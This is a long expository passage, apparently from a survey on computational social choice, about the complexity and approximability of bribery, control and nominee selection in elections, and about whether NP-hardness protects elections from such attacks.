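Parliaments often vote on proposals in a fixed order, called the agenda. Under the amendment procedure, which the United States and the United Kingdom use, the first proposal faces the second, the winner faces the third, and so on. Under the successive procedure, which is common in Germany, Denmark and other European countries, the winner is the first proposal that a majority of voters prefer to all the later ones.

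In the five-voter election with the agenda b, a, p, c, the amendment procedure elects b, the Condorcet winner. The successive procedure rejects b because only v3 and v5 rank b first. It then elects a, because v1, v2 and v3 prefer a to both p and c. If the chair removes a, three voters rank b first, so b wins.

Yang found that adding and deleting candidates is in P under the amendment procedure, whether the aim is to make a candidate win or lose. Under the successive procedure, for both aims, adding candidates is W[2]-hard with respect to the number added, and deleting them is W[1]-hard with respect to the number deleted. An example shows the connection between deletion and Clique. Suppose p is first on the agenda and needs a majority of first places, and many voters rank p third, behind the two ends of a link. Deleting k nodes puts p on top of k(k − 1)/2 of these votes only if the nodes form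 a clique.

The complexity of voter control depends on p's position on the agenda. If p comes first, the successive procedure is easy to control, because the chair only has to delete voters who don't rank p first. Deleting voters to make p win is FPT with respect to the number of candidates before p on the agenda, but W[2]-hard when p comes last. Under the amendment procedure, a candidate who comes first wins only if they are the Condorcet winner, so the hardness results for Condorcet voting apply directly.

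With few voters in total, Yang left open whether any of the four kinds of candidate control is FPT under the successive procedure.

### Parties choosing their nominees

In many elections, parties rather than a chair decide which candidates run. The Democrats replaced Joe Biden with Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election, and Poland's Civic Platform made a similar change in 2020. In the usual model, the candidates are divided into parties, each party nominates one of its members, and everyone knows how the voters rank all the possible nominees. Possible President is the problem of deciding whether a given party can win for some choice of nominees by the other parties, and Necessary President is the problem of deciding whether a given nominee wins whomever the other parties nominate.

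If there are t parties with at most s members each, there are at most s^t ways to nominate candidates. Both problems are therefore in XP with respect to the number of parties, and FPT with respect to t and s together. Having few voters and small parties is usually no help:

| Rule | Possible President, 2 voters | 3 voters | 4 or more voters | Number of parties as parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
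| Copeland, α < 1 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Copeland, α = 1 | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Maximin | P | P | NP-complete | FPT |
| Schulze | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |

All the NP-completeness results hold even if no party has more than two members. The results for Copeland and maximin come from *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (Schlotter and Cechlárová, 2025), which uses the unique-winner model. For Copeland, the W[1]-hardness holds for any fixed number of voters that is at least four. The paper leaves open whether having few parties makes the problem easier when there are only two or three voters.

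*Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues, 2026) proves the results for Schulze's rule in the nonunique-winner model. With two voters, one candidate beats another only if both voters agree, so p wins unless both prefer the same rival to p. The algorithm crosses out all such rivals and checks that every other party still has someone to nominate. If only v1 and v2 vote, it crosses out a, so p can win unless a is the only member of a party. With three voters, majorities can form cycles and the problem becomes NP-complete, though for exactly three voters it is FPT with respect to the number of parties.

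Necessary President is easier under several rules, because a single rival who finishes ahead of p is enough to show that p is not a necessary president. Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026) prove in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* that the problem is in P for Borda, maximin and Copeland. Under Borda, each nominee y from a third party adds N(r, y) − N(p, y) to rival r's lead over p, regardless of who else runs. An algorithm can therefore choose the worst nominee for p from each party separately. The same test works for any candidate. In the five-voter election, suppose a and c form one party and b and p each run alone. Then b is a necessary president, because b ties with a at 6 points if a runs and wins with 8 points if c does.

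Under k-approval, a nominee's effect depends on who else is running, and Necessary President is coNP-complete even when every party has at most two members. (A problem is coNP-complete if deciding whether the answer is no is NP-complete.) Necessary President under k-approval is also W[2]-hard with respect to the number of parties, but FPT with respect to the number of different rankings among the voters. Under ranked pairs, the problem is coNP-complete even with 12 voters and at most two members per party, and W[1]-hard with respect to the number of parties even with 20 voters.

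## Approximately cheapest bribery and control

A briber who cannot compute the cheapest bribery may settle for one that costs slightly more. An approximation algorithm has ratio r if it runs in polynomial time and always finds a successful bribery that costs at most r times as much as the cheapest one. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) achieves ratio 1 + ε for every fixed ε > 0, though the exponent in its running time may grow as ε shrinks. If the running time is also polynomial in 1/ε, the scheme is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS).

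Weighted $Bribery under plurality is NP-complete even with two candidates, but it has an FPTAS, which Faliszewski published in 2008, so a briber can come within 1% of the optimum in polynomial time. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra note that the FPTAS builds on their result that the problem is in P when prices are small. Rounding can make large prices small. Suppose there are 100 voters and the most expensive vote in the cheapest bribery costs 1,000,000. Rounding every price up to a multiple of 1,000 adds at most 100,000 to that bribery, or 10% of its cost. Counted in thousands, the relevant prices are then whole numbers up to 1,000, which the exact algorithm can handle. The price of the most expensive vote isn't known in advance, but the algorithm can try each voter's price in turn.

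### Swap bribery and free swaps

Under most rules, swap bribery cannot be approximated at any ratio unless P equals NP. The possible winner problem reduces to swap bribery with free swaps and a budget of 0. If the cheapest bribery costs 0, an approximation algorithm must find one that also costs 0, because any ratio times 0 is 0, even a ratio that grows with the size of the election. Any approximation algorithm would therefore solve the possible winner problem. *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* draws this conclusion for Borda, Copeland, maximin, and k-approval with k ≥ 2.

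The difficulty would remain even if the free swaps had a small price, because it comes from the wide range of prices. Five voters and four candidates have 30 pairs to swap in total. If each formerly free swap costs 1 and every other swap costs 3,000, a completion that makes p win costs at most 30, while any other bribery costs at least 3,000. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below 100 could still distinguish the two cases.

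Dorn and Schlotter observe that if all prices lie between 1 and δ, a simple algorithm for k-approval finds a bribery that costs at most δ times the optimum. It uses minimum-cost flow to find a successful bribery with as few swaps as possible, regardless of their prices. If that bribery has s swaps, it costs at most δs. The cheapest bribery needs at least s swaps, so it costs at least s. Finding the exact optimum for 2-approval is NP-complete even when every swap costs 1 or 1.01, but in that case the algorithm's bribery costs at most 1% more than the optimum.

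### Twice the cheapest shift bribery

Shift bribery is easier to approximate because each move helps p in a predictable way. Suppose the cheapest shift bribery under Borda moves p up k places in total. Then p gains k points and each rival loses at most k, so no rival can have started more than 2k points ahead of p. Moving p up 2k places in total therefore makes p win, whichever votes are changed.

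If every place costs 1, the briber can make moves at random until p wins and pay at most twice the minimum. In the five-voter election, b leads p by 5 points, so any five moves are enough, although the cheapest bribery takes four. Bredereck and colleagues note that for convex prices it is enough to keep buying the cheapest available place.

With other prices, the second k places may cost far more than the first, so Elkind and colleagues' algorithm buys in two stages. It first buys the cheapest k places, which cost no more than the optimal bribery. Suppose j of these places also belong to the optimal bribery. If the briber had bought only those j, buying the other k − j places in the optimal bribery would make p win, so buying any 2(k − j) further places would too. The first stage has already bought k − j of these. The second stage buys the cheapest k − j places that remain, which again cost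 no more than the optimal bribery. Since k and j are unknown, the algorithm tries every combination.

*Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* extends the ratio of 2 to all scoring rules, even with weighted voters. Points can now be very large numbers, so in each of the two stages the algorithm goes through possible amounts of money instead and computes the most points p can gain for each. Rounding the prices makes this fast but raises the ratio to 2 + ε. To get back to 2, the algorithm guesses one voter who accounts for at least 1/n of the optimal cost, where n is the number of voters, and buys exactly the optimal move for that voter. The cost of this move then counts once in the bound instead of twice, which saves at least 1/n of the optimal cost, enough to cover the rounding error when ε = 1/n.

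Spending all the money in one stage can be much worse than splitting it between two. In one of the paper's examples, a rival c leads p by 40 points. In each of 40 votes, p is directly below c, and moving p past c costs 20. Each of these moves gains p a point and takes one from c, so twenty of them close the gap for 400. One further voter ranks p last and charges slightly less than 20 per place on average for long moves. A one-stage algorithm that always buys the most points for its money spends any budget above 200 on this voter. In that vote, p passes other candidates before reaching c, so c loses no points and p must move up 40 places, which costs 770. The two-stage algorithm spends 200 in each stage and finds the optimal bribery.

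### As close as the briber likes

*Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) gave the first PTAS for shift bribery under Borda and the other scoring rules. The simplest version is for Borda with unit prices. Suppose the cheapest bribery takes 100 moves and the briber accepts 10% more. The 100 moves raise p's score by 100 and take a total of 100 points from the rivals. A rival who starts more than 110 points ahead of p must lose more than ten of those points, so there are fewer than ten such rivals.

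The algorithm first finds an exact solution for these few rivals. It goes through the votes one by one and records in a table the fewest moves needed to take each possible combination of points from them. The table has one dimension per rival, so it stays manageable. The solution uses at most 100 moves. The algorithm then makes moves anywhere until the total reaches 110. Now p has gained 110 points, enough to catch every rival who was not far ahead, and it has already caught the others.

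In general, fewer than 1/ε rivals start more than (1 + ε)k points ahead, and the algorithm adds about εk moves at the end. It tries every plausible k and runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε. The same kind of table also gives a faster exact algorithm when p needs only t moves, in time 2^O(t) times a polynomial instead of 2^O(t²).

When k is large, linear programming does better. Faliszewski and his co-authors allow p to move up by fractions of a place and then round the solution. At most √k rivals start more than k + √k points ahead, and each of them can cause fractional moves in at most one vote. Rounding those votes down leaves p at most √k points short, and √k extra moves make up the difference. If the best bribery takes 10,000 moves, this algorithm finds one with at most 10,100. Using the table for small k and the linear program for large k gives a scheme in which the exponent of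 the input size no longer depends on ε.

With arbitrary prices, the extra moves at the end could cost more than all the others together. The general PTAS therefore guesses the voters on whom the optimal bribery spends the most, and how far it moves p in each of their votes. For ε = 0.1, it guesses 800 voters. The algorithm buys those moves, and each remaining vote accounts for at most 0.125% of the optimal bribery's total cost. Two linear programs then find a nearly optimal solution with fractional moves in fewer than 21 votes, and rounding these up adds little to the cost.

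This scheme works for every scoring rule, even if each voter has a different list of points. But an algorithm that tries every set of 800 voters is impractical even though it takes polynomial time, so the ratio of 2 is more useful in practice. For arbitrary or all-or-nothing prices, no scheme can have an exponent that is independent of ε unless FPT equals W[1]. If the optimal cost were B, such a scheme with ε = 1/(2B) would find a solution that costs at most B + 1/2, which means exactly B when prices are whole numbers. Shift bribery would then be FPT with respect to the budget B, but it is W[1]-hard for this parameter.

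If every voter charges 1 for any upward move, however far, a much simpler method works. The briber pays the voters who rank p lowest to put p on top, one after another, until p wins. This costs at most 1.5 times the optimum plus 1.

### Maximin and Copeland

Under maximin, the best possible ratio grows with the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* fixes a final score s for p and works out how many more votes p needs against each rival. In the five-voter election, b has a maximin score of 3, a has 2 and p has 1. For s = 2, p needs one more vote against a to reach a score of 2, and one more against b to bring b down to 2. Moving p past b and a in v1 provides both votes.

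Choosing moves so that p passes every rival often enough is a covering problem. Caragiannis and co-authors found an O(log m)-approximation algorithm for this problem while studying Dodgson scores, and it also works for maximin. Set Cover reduces to shift bribery under maximin in a way that preserves approximation ratios. No polynomial-time algorithm achieves a better than logarithmic ratio for Set Cover unless P equals NP, so the ratio for maximin is optimal up to a constant factor.

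For Copeland, the same paper gives only a ratio of m. The algorithm first prices each rival in a vote separately, as if p could pass that rival without passing those in between. Suppose v3, who ranks b > a > c > p, charges 2, 3 and 7 for moving p up one, two and three places. The algorithm sets a price of 2 for passing c, 3 for passing a and 7 for passing b. The resulting microbribery problem is easy to solve because only p's contests change. The algorithm then moves p past the highest chosen rival in each vote, which never costs more than the total price of the chosen rivals. In the worst case, that total overestimates the cost of a move by a factor of m. In v3's vote, the prices for passing all three rivals add up to 12, though moving p to the top costs 7.

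Faliszewski and his co-authors explain why a much better ratio for Copeland is unlikely. They reduce from Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k points in a network with as many links among them as possible. Each link becomes a candidate who beats p. Each point has one voter, who ranks its links directly above p and charges 1 to put p on top. To beat a link's candidate, p has to pass it in the votes of both the link's endpoints. If the briber pays k voters, p therefore beats as many of these candidates as there are links among the corresponding k points.

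Suppose an algorithm pays r times as many voters as necessary. The points corresponding to these voters have enough links among them, and some k of those points contain roughly 1/r² of those links. An approximation ratio of r for Copeland therefore gives a ratio of about r² for Densest k-Subgraph. This holds for both unit and all-or-nothing prices. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Densest k-Subgraph within every polynomial factor, such as the hundredth root of the network's size. If they are right, the same is true of shift bribery under Copeland.

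Shift bribery under Copeland is also hard to approximate when only a few voters are bribed. Faliszewski et al. prove that the problem, parameterized by the number of bribed voters, is W[1]-hard to approximate within any constant factor, even with unit prices.

### Few voters or few candidates

The cheapest shift bribery is easy to approximate when there are few voters, even under Copeland. Bredereck and colleagues give schemes for Borda, maximin and Copeland that achieve a ratio of 1 + ε in FPT time with respect to the number of voters, for all the price families they study. Solving the problem exactly is W[1]-hard for this parameter unless prices are all-or-nothing.

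Rounding gives such a scheme. With five voters and ε = 0.1, the briber can use one fiftieth of the largest payment as the smallest unit of money, so each voter receives between 0 and 50 units. There are 51⁵, or about 345 million, ways to set the five payments, regardless of the number of candidates. For each way, the briber moves p up each voter's ranking as far as the payment allows. This finds a bribery within 10% of the optimum because moving p further up never hurts p under these three rules.

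Bredereck and colleagues have a similar approximation scheme for elections with few candidates, but it requires sortable prices. Knop and colleagues later found exact algorithms that are FPT in the number of candidates and allow any prices, so the approximation is no longer necessary in theory.

### Control

In control problems, the goal is usually to minimise the number of candidates or voters that the chair adds or deletes. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2026) completes a study that Brelsford began in 2007 and determines which NP-hard control problems have approximation algorithms under plurality, Condorcet and approval voting. It uses the unique-winner model, and its results also hold for weighted voters. In the table, "none" means that no approximation exists at any ratio unless P equals NP, and a dash means that the problem is in P.

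| Type of control | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates, win or lose | None | – | – |
| Deleting candidates, win | Ratio m | – | – |
| Deleting candidates, lose | None | – | – |
| Partition or run-off partition of candidates, win or lose | None | – | – |
| Adding or deleting voters, win | – | None | Logarithmic |
| Partition of voters, win | None (TP), – (TE) | None | None |
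| Partition of voters, lose | None (TP), – (TE) | – | – |

Control by partition is hard even to approximate. Every successful partition is acceptable, because the chair has no limit to meet. Whatever quantity an approximation algorithm tries to optimise, it must return a successful partition whenever one exists, and doing so already solves the NP-complete problem.

Several other entries have the same explanation, which is that finding any successful plan is hard even without a limit on its size. In the earlier Hitting Set example under plurality, the chair can add any of eight sets of spoilers, but r loses only if the chair adds element 2 alone. Removing the limit on the number of spoilers does not make that set easier to find.

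The Condorcet results are more surprising because the chair can delete any number of voters. Under plurality or approval voting, the chair could use this power to keep only voters who support p alone, if there are any. This may not work under Condorcet voting, where p must beat every rival. There may be no voter who ranks p first, and if the chair deletes every voter, p beats nobody.

For adding voters, Bui and his co-authors construct an election in which the votes themselves limit how many voters can be added. Suppose the candidates are p, c and nine elements. Two registered voters rank the elements first, then p, then c. Two others rank p first, then c, then the elements. So p ties with every element at 2 to 2 and beats c by 4 to 0. Each unregistered voter represents a triple and ranks its three elements first, then c, then p, then the other elements.

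Every added voter prefers c to p, so p no longer beats c if the chair adds four or more. If the chair adds three voters whose triples do not overlap, p beats every element and c by 4 to 3. If the triples overlap, or the chair adds fewer than three voters, some element at least ties with p. The chair can therefore succeed only by finding an exact cover, even with no limit on the number of added voters.

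### Approval voters and plurality candidates

Under approval voting, adding voters to make p win is another covering problem. For every rival with at least as many approvals as p, the chair must add enough voters who approve of p but not of that rival. If a rival is 3 approvals ahead, the chair needs 4 such voters. A known algorithm for covering programs comes within a factor of O(log m) of the minimum number of added voters. The same approach works for deleting voters.

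A reduction from Set Cover shows that this ratio is the best possible, up to a constant factor. There are no registered voters, and each set becomes an unregistered voter who approves of p and every element outside the set. If the sets are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, adding both voters gives p two approvals and each element one. In general, p wins alone exactly when the added voters' sets cover every element.

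A simple approximation algorithm for making p win under plurality by deleting candidates is to delete everyone except p. With m candidates, this always succeeds and deletes at most m times as many as necessary, but that guarantee is too weak to be useful. Bui and colleagues also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do very well, by a reduction from Minimum k-Union, the problem of choosing k of the given sets whose union is as small as possible.

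The elements become candidates, and each set has a voter who ranks the set's elements first and then p. To win, p needs k more first places, and it gains one from a set's voter only if the chair deletes every element of that set. A large group of buffer candidates makes deleting p's main rival useless, because the rival's votes pass to the next buffer candidate. The chair therefore has to find k sets with a small union. Under a conjecture about detecting dense parts of random networks of sets, the approximation ratio must grow at least as fast as m^(1/4), where m is the number of candidates. For 10,000 candidates, ignoring constant factors, the best ratio would then be between 10 and 10,000.

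### Participatory budgeting

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. Each voter approves of any number of projects, and a rule selects projects that the city can afford. Schierreich and Sornat (2026) study two such rules in *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules*. GreedyAV goes through the projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that fits within the remaining budget. GreedyCost does the same but orders projects by approvals divided by cost.

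In one of their examples, the budget is 63 and GreedyAV considers six projects in this order:

| Project | Approvals | Cost | Money left before it | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 4 | 50 | 63 | Yes |
| p2 | 3 | 20 | 13 | No |
| p4 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| p3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | No |
| p6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| p5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |

If someone removes p6 from the ballot, 3 units are left for p5, and the city funds it. The minimum number of deletions needed to get a project funded indicates how close it came to being funded, which can help officials explain the result to its supporters. Computing this number is NP-hard under both rules. If every project costs the same, the problem is in P, so the hardness comes from differences in cost.

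Deleting all projects except p always gets p funded if the budget covers p. First trying to delete every set of up to five projects, for example, improves the approximation ratio from m to m/5. Schierreich and Sornat prove that a much better ratio, m^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, is NP-hard to achieve under both rules, even with three voters.

The proof uses sums of money to represent an exact cover. In the six triples from the Hare example, every element from 1 to 6 belongs to exactly three triples. Each triple becomes a project that costs 4^i + 4^j + 4^l, where i, j and l are its elements. Project p costs 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460, and the budget is three times that, 16,380. GreedyAV considers the triples first, and together they use up the budget.

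Deleting the projects for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} frees 84 + 5,376 = 5,460, exactly enough for p. Deleting projects for triples frees exactly this amount only if those triples together contain each element exactly once. In base 4, the freed amount has a digit for each element, which counts the deleted triples that contain it. No count exceeds 3, so there are no carries between digits.

The construction places two groups of guard projects between the triples and p so that the chair cannot succeed simply by freeing more money. Each guard costs 10,921 in one group and 5,461 in the other. If deletions free more than 5,460, a guard is funded and at most 5,459 remains, which is one unit less than p needs. To avoid this, the chair would have to delete a whole group of guards. With 3N elements, each group contains N³ guards, so the chair needs N deletions if an exact cover exists and at least N³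 otherwise. Even a rough approximation of the number of deletions needed could therefore determine whether an exact cover exists.

Exact algorithms look more promising for this problem. Faliszewski and co-authors found that, for most projects in real elections, the number of deletions needed rarely exceeds ten. Deciding whether r deletions suffice is W[1]-hard with respect to r, even with three voters. But it is fixed-parameter tractable for the combined parameter of r and the number of different costs, and real projects often share costs because proposers use round numbers or ask for the maximum allowed.

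The problem is also FPT if voters and different costs are both few, with their two numbers together as the parameter, as long as the rule considers projects with equal approvals and equal cost one after another. With n voters and c different costs, there are at most (n + 1)c kinds of project, each defined by a number of approvals and a cost. For each kind, the algorithm guesses whether the budget will cover all the projects of that kind that remain after the deletions. It then uses an integer program to find how many projects of each kind to delete.

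## Does computational hardness protect elections?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that computational difficulty would protect elections from voters who lie. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, call this a "thrilling suggestion", although their own results undermine it. Applied to bribery and control, the argument runs as follows:

1. To change the result, an attacker has to solve a computational problem, such as finding the right voters to bribe.
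2. That problem is NP-hard.
3. Nobody can solve NP-hard problems in practice once the election is large.
4. The election is therefore safe from this attack.

Yang traces much of the research on control to the belief that complexity is a robust barrier against it. That belief is justified only if its premises hold for the elections that attackers actually face.

An attacker may not have to solve the problem exactly. A briber with money to spare can use a plan that costs slightly more than the cheapest one, and for several NP-hard problems a fast algorithm finds such a plan. Bui and colleagues accept this objection and conclude that anyone who treats NP-hardness as protection must also rule out good approximations. Ruling them out is possible for some problems, such as adding candidates under plurality.

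Even when an approximation algorithm exists, the extra cost of its solution may matter. The algorithm for adding voters under approval voting guarantees only that the number added is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Brandt and colleagues argue that a campaign manager may not be able to afford to bring the extra voters to the polls.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so a program might still quickly solve all but one in a million instances of an NP-hard problem. The proofs in earlier sections use elections constructed to encode exact covers or cliques, and real votes may never have that structure.

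*Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (Rothe and Schend, 2012) reports the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. The numbers of voters and candidates were each 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, and 500 elections were generated for each of the 36 combinations. In one model, every vote was equally likely. In the other, called Two Mainstreams, each voter cast one of two common votes with probability 1/3 each, and otherwise cast some other vote. With n voters, the chair could add or delete at most n/3 voters or candidates. A program tried sets of voters or candidates one at a time, starting with the most promising, and stopped after ten minutes if it had no answer.

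The table gives some of the results. The first figure in each cell is for equally likely votes and the second is for Two Mainstreams. TP means that all tied winners of a preliminary advance to the final.

| Rule and type of control | Aim | Control found, lowest to highest share over the 36 sizes | Out of time, share of all elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, adding candidates | Win | 0–20%; 0–3% | 50%; 34% |
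| Plurality, adding candidates | Lose | 70–99%; 47–60% | 7%; 25% |
| Bucklin, deleting voters | Win | 2–100%; 1–42% | 11%; 7% |
| Fallback, partition of voters (TP) | Win | 1–53%; 1–20% | 40%; 50% |
| Fallback, partition of voters (TP) | Lose | 37–100%; 27–87% | 6%; 17% |

The program usually found a way to make a candidate lose, even in partition of voters, where the hardness proofs are among the most involved. Rothe and Schend suggest that it succeeded there because the elections in those proofs have a very complex structure that random votes are unlikely to produce.

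The program ran out of time far more often when the chair wanted a candidate to win, leaving 34% to 65% of elections undecided for the constructive types of candidate control. These timeouts don't show that the elections were safe, because the program searches by brute force. If the chair may delete up to 21 of 64 voters, there are about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ sets to try, and a better algorithm might avoid most of them. Schlotter and Cechlárová mention later work by Gurski and a co-author, who wrote control problems as binary linear programs and also tested them on random elections. Programs that compute the margin of victory under instant-runoff voting, another NP-complete problem, already work on real elections.

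A low success rate does not show that hardness protects elections either, because there may be no successful action to find. In plurality elections with two mainstreams and up to 32 candidates, the program never ran out of time on partition of voters under TP. It found a partition that made the chosen candidate win in at most 13% of the elections, and in the rest no such partition existed.

These experiments also have limits, because few chairs could remove a third of the electorate and real votes do not follow either model closely. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011) defend hardness results on similar grounds in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, writing that experiments depend on assumptions about how people vote and typically come without theorems.

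A theorem by Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan shows that the probability of successful manipulation cannot fall to zero very quickly as elections grow. Brandt and colleagues point out that it could still fall to zero slowly, so the theorem does not show that any reasonable rule can often be manipulated, although many people read it that way. They add that the theorem assumes voters' rankings are random and independent, which real voters' rankings do not seem to be.

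Faliszewski and his co-authors regard NP-hardness as a first step towards a theory of average-case hardness, a goal they call difficult but not proven impossible. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it implies that a proof of NP-hardness does not by itself make an election safe.

### Candidates on a line

The attacker's problem may not be NP-hard when the votes have some structure. In many elections, the candidates have positions on a single scale, such as left to right, and voters like a candidate less the further that candidate is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black introduced this model in 1948. A collection of rankings is single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that, whenever y lies between x and z, every voter who prefers x to y also prefers y to z. Equivalently, for every t, each voter's top t candidates are next to one another on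 the line. Approval votes are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter approves of an unbroken stretch of them.

Each voter's last choice is at one end of the line, the second-to-last choice is at one end of the remaining candidates, and so on. A given line with m candidates therefore allows only 2^(m−1) rankings, which is 8 of the 24 possible rankings for four candidates and 512 of 3,628,800 for ten.

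The five-voter election narrowly fails to be single-peaked. Four of its rankings fit the line c, b, a, p, but v4 ranks p > b > a > c, and a lies between p and b on that line. No other line fits all five rankings. Some voter ranks c last and another ranks p last, so c and p must be at the ends. The only other possible order is c, a, b, p, which doesn't fit v2's ranking of a > p > b > c because b lies between a and p.

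*The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) proved that every NP-hardness result for adding or deleting candidates or voters under plurality and approval voting disappears when votes are single-peaked. With the candidates ordered along a line, a candidate's plurality score depends only on the nearest remaining candidate on each side, because a voter who prefers x to both of these neighbours prefers x to everyone else. The chair's choices therefore interact only locally, which makes polynomial-time algorithms possible.

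Brandt and colleagues extended the approach to bribery. Suppose the line is p, w, x, y, z and eight approval voters have the following ballots:

- Three approve of w only.
- Two approve of x only.
- One approves of x and y.
- One approves of y only.
- One approves of y and z.

Candidates w, x and y have three approvals each, z has one and p has none. The briber can pay two voters, who will then approve only of p. This gives p two approvals, so w, x and y must each lose one for p to tie for first.

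In general, it is hard to choose between a voter who approves of x and y and one who approves of y and z, because each hurts a rival whom the other does not. The algorithm avoids this difficulty by starting from the right end of the line. The rightmost rival who has to lose an approval is y, so the algorithm picks the supporter of y whose approvals reach furthest to the left, which is the voter for x and y. Approvals to the right of y no longer matter, because z is not ahead of p. The second payment goes to one of w's supporters, and p, w, x and y tie with two approvals each. If the briber had started with the voter for y and z, w and x would still have had three approvals each, and a second payment could not have lowered both totals because no single voter approves of both.

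If p has rivals on both sides, the algorithm handles the right side first and then the left. The general hardness proof fails here because it needs sets of approvals that cannot all be unbroken stretches of one line. In the earlier exact-cover instance, the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. If each were an unbroken stretch, 4 and 5 would lie beyond 2 at one end of the first triple, and 5 and 6 would lie beyond 1 at the other end, so 5 would have to be in two places.

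For rules based on head-to-head contests, finding the median voter replaces this search. If an odd number of voters are ordered by the position of their favourites on the line, the median voter's favourite beats every other candidate. Against any rival on one side, it has the support of the median voter and everyone on the other side, who together form a majority.

Suppose v4 ranks p > a > b > c instead, so that all five votes fit the line c, b, a, p. The voters' favourites, in order along the line, are b, b, a, a and p, so a is the Condorcet winner. To make p the median voter's favourite, the briber needs two more voters to put p first. The only ranking that puts p first and still fits the line is p > a > b > c. If every swap costs 1, v2 charges 1 to switch to it, v1 charges 2, v3 4 and v5 5, so the briber pays v1 and v2 a total of 3.

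*Algorithms for Swap and Shift Bribery in Structured Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a general algorithm. For each voter, the algorithm computes the cheapest way to achieve each of three outcomes: the voter's favourite is to the left of p, to the right of p, or p itself. It then uses minimum-cost flow to choose an outcome for each voter.

| Problem | Arbitrary votes | Single-peaked votes |
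|---|---|---|
| Approval, adding or deleting voters to make p win | NP-complete | P |
| Approval, bribery | NP-complete | P |
| Plurality, adding or deleting candidates | NP-complete | P |
| Maximin, swap bribery | NP-complete | P |
| Borda, shift bribery at unit prices | NP-complete | P |
| Llull, partition of voters to make p win | NP-complete | P |
| Llull, weighted $Bribery | NP-complete | NP-complete |

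Weighted $Bribery stays hard in single-peaked elections because its difficulty comes from the weights and prices, not the rankings. Under plurality it is NP-complete even with two candidates, and every two-candidate election is single-peaked.

When votes are single-peaked, no voter gains by lying under a rule that elects the median voter's favourite. However, Faliszewski and colleagues argue that organisations usually cannot change their voting rule when they suspect that votes are single-peaked. A rule that removes the incentive to lie may also still be open to bribery and control.

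### Voters who do not fit the line

Few electorates are perfectly single-peaked. In an election about taxes, some people may vote according to the candidates' religion, race or gender. The 2011 paper calls such voters mavericks and examines how many are needed to restore the hardness.

For approval voting, bribery and control by adding or deleting voters stay in P as long as the number of mavericks grows at most logarithmically with the input size. The algorithm for adding or deleting voters tries every subset of the mavericks and treats the remaining decisions as single-peaked. The number of subsets doubles with each maverick, from 1,024 for ten mavericks to about 10³⁰ for 100. When the chair adds voters, only mavericks among the unregistered voters count towards the logarithmic limit.

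Fewer exceptions are enough to make candidate control under plurality hard. The problem is in P for any constant number of mavericks, but NP-complete if their number can grow as even a small fixed power of the input size. It is also NP-complete if all voters may rank any candidate first and follow the line only from second place down. But it is in P if every ranking is within a fixed number of swaps of one that fits the line, as v4's is.

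These theorems therefore do not cover large electorates with many mavericks, such as one voter in ten. The problems may be hard again for those electorates, but this would again be worst-case hardness, so the same doubts about typical elections would apply.

Weighted manipulation, where voters of different weights coordinate their votes, can become hard with a single maverick. Under veto, a voter who follows the line can veto only a candidate at one of its two ends. With k mavericks and at least k + 3 candidates, at least one candidate in the middle therefore has no vetoes. The manipulators' preferred candidate then wins only if nobody vetoes that candidate, which is easy to check. With fewer candidates, the mavericks can veto everyone in the middle, and the manipulators may have to divide their weight precisely between the two ends, which makes the problem NP-complete.

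### What the attacker knows

In most models, the attacker knows every vote, which helps the attacker. The hardness results also hold under partial knowledge, because complete knowledge is a special case of it and a problem that is NP-hard in a special case is NP-hard in general. The polynomial-time algorithms, however, may stop working when some votes are uncertain.

Under plurality in the original five-voter election, the briber can pay 1 to swap a and p in v2, which ties p with b at two votes each. But suppose the briber is not sure whether v1 ranks a or b first. If v1 ranks b first, b has three votes and p loses. To guarantee success, the briber can also swap a and b in v3, which raises the total cost from 1 to 2. Then p and one rival have two votes each and the other rival has one, whichever candidate v1 supports.

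Uncertainty can also make the computation harder. When the votes are fully known, checking whether a plan works only takes a recount. When they are partly known, deciding whether it could work is the possible winner problem, which is NP-complete under 2-approval and Borda. *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* studies adding and deleting voters in such settings. In practice, an attacker with good polls may accept a plan that will probably work, in which case neither the higher cost nor the harder problem stops the attack.

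### Voters who take the money and disobey

The usual models also assume that bribed voters do as they are told. *How Hard is Safe Bribery?* (Karia, Mallick and Dey, 2022) drops this assumption. In an example from the paper, candidates *a*, *b* and *c* have 10, 8 and 4 votes in a plurality election. The briber likes *c* best and *b* least, and pays six of *a*'s supporters to vote for *c*. If all six obey, *c* wins with 10 votes. If only three do, *a* and *c* have 7 votes each and *b* wins with 8, which is worse for the briber than the original result.

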